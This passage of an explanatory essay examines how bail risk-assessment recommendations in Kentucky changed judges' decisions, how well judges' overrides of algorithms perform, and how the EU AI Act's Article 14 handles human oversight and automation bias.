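Albright also compared defendants with 13 points, the highest score that brought a recommendation of no money bail, with those who had 14. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to set no money bail for defendants with 13 points than for those with 14. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for the first group and "high" for the second. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

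This figure may be slightly too high, because discussing the risk level was optional before the law and compulsory afterwards. Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk level before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). After adjusting for the remaining cases, she puts the recommendation's effect at between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

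She found a similar result for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. The share without money bail rose by 14 or 15 percentage points from a base of 66%, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new from the words "low risk" in these cases.

### Was it fear of blame?

Albright told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". A judge who received a recommendation to release would then expect less blame if the defendant committed another crime, so she would need less confidence before choosing leniency.

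The evidence fits this explanation, but Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. The legislature may also have persuaded some judges that money bail was unfair or that the jails were too full, and others may have thought they should do what the legislature asked. Her comparison rules out the idea that recommendations matter only as predictions, but it doesn't distinguish fear of blame from respect for the law.

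The law also required judges to give a reason for setting money bail against the recommendation, but not for following it. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The requirement and the recommendations began together, so we can't tell how much effect either would have had alone. Comparing judges shortly before an election with judges who had just won one would help test whether fear of blame explains the effect. If it does, the recommendation should matter more to those about to face the voters.

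Albright cites evidence that judges react to public pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges made harsher decisions after a local defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime. The judges may have feared blame, but the frightening case may also have made them overestimate how dangerous other defendants were.

Having to give a reason did not make judges follow the recommendation every time. If 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail before the law and about 46% did afterwards, judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of these cases. A case brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed risk assessments, and that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration.

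That last finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Albright's. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. If half would have, a 15-point increase in lenient bail would keep only 7.5 more defendants in every 100 out of jail. Changes in other decisions could further reduce the effect on the total jail population.

### When judges override an algorithm

Whether it is good for judges to follow recommendations more often depends on how good their overrides are. Researchers can't just count the mistakes, because they can't observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to address this. They estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode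 it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

These results suggest that discouraging overrides would often improve bail decisions. But the other 10% of judges did at least as well as the algorithm, and a rule that makes every override harder would discourage theirs too. The study doesn't show whether having to give reasons would make judges better at choosing when to override, because it compares judges with an algorithm, not judges who are accountable with judges who aren't.

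An invented example shows what is at stake. Ten judges each override 100 recommendations. In nine judges' cases, the override is the better decision 40 times out of 100, and in the tenth judge's cases it is better 70 times. A new rule requires a written reason for each override, and everyone gives up half of their overrides, without regard to which were right:

| | Bad overrides prevented | Good overrides lost | Net effect on correct decisions |
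|---|---|---|---|
| Nine weaker judges | 270 | 180 | +90 |
| One stronger judge | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| All ten | 285 | 215 | +70 |

The court makes 70 more correct decisions, but the rule has made its best judge worse, and no judge has learned from the rule how to recognise a bad recommendation. If the court later replaced the algorithm with a less accurate one, the rule would discourage judges from overriding it when overrides were most needed.

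Like the rule that Jones and colleagues tested, the Kentucky law and the antibiotic alert put a burden on people who disagreed with the advice, whether or not it was right. This was defensible, because the law was meant to keep more people out of jail and the alert to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. The same rule is much riskier when users are supposed to catch the aid's errors.

An organisation could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, whether or not the person followed the aid. The expected paperwork would then be the same for following the aid as for overriding it. Someone would have to check the reasons against the case file, or people would soon learn to give a stock reason, such as "flight risk", every time.

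### The missing evidence on newer AI systems

Kentucky's checklist was simple enough to fill in by hand, and the antibiotic alert applied a written guideline. For AI systems introduced since 2024, no published study seems to have measured how often people followed right and wrong outputs before and after a change in who had to sign or justify the decision. Organisations often introduce the system and the new rule together, so nobody can separate their effects afterwards.

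Evidence from US immigration detention has a similar problem. Albright describes a 2024 paper by Hausman, who found that release rates fell by 50% after immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk assessment. But the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so officers may have been responding to the new predictions as well as the missing recommendations.

A hospital already using an AI system could test a duty to give reasons by introducing it in one department at a time, in random order. Departments still waiting for the rule would be the comparison group, as the education-only practices were in the antibiotic trial. The hospital would also have to review a sample of cases in which doctors followed the AI, since complaints and lawsuits reveal only some of its mistakes. If doctors rejected more wrong outputs after the change, but no more right ones, the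 rule would have improved their judgment.

### What the EU's AI Act assumes

Lawmakers have already acted without such evidence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to supply them in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

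Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias the Act mentions. The European Parliament had earlier referred to experiments on the subject, but the final law explains little of the research behind the term.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those mentioned above, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The stated reason for the first delay was that the technical standards and the bodies that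 assess compliance were not ready.

Article 14 assumes that awareness helps people resist automation bias, but the experiments give this limited support. Teaching Skitka's students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and recruiters who had been warned about an AI dashboard's errors checked more but did not choose better applicants. The article gives people the power to override the system but does not require them to justify following or overriding it. It therefore avoids the one-sided pressure of the Kentucky law, but it also gives no one a reason to expect questions about a recommendation they accepted without checking.

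The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to enable awareness should fall on the deployer, either instead of the provider or as well. Automation bias occurs in the deployer's organisation and depends partly on motivation and working conditions that the provider doesn't control. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't decide whether a bank's managers will ask loan officers about their decisions.

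The article does leave room for accountability, because providers may specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out. A provider could tell a bank to review a random sample of decisions and ask the staff for their reasons. Whether the bank would learn anything from this depends on what it counts as a good process, since a manager who only wants proof that staff used the system will reward them for following it.

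Enforcing a duty of awareness will also be difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, an authority that wants to prove automation bias often has no independent way of knowing what the correct decision was. A regulator could ask deployers to include some test cases with known errors, much as Skitka put false directives into her simulated flight, and see how many the staff caught. This would be better evidence than a signed statement that staff have read about automation bias, because it would measure what they do.

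Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to find a person by their face. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. If each would accept 20% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 4%. But if the second person usually trusted the first, they could both accept close to 20%. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, though the members of each pair didn't have to verify anything separately. The benefit of the European rule will therefore depend on whether the second person looks at the evidence before learning what the first decided. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check as disproportionate.
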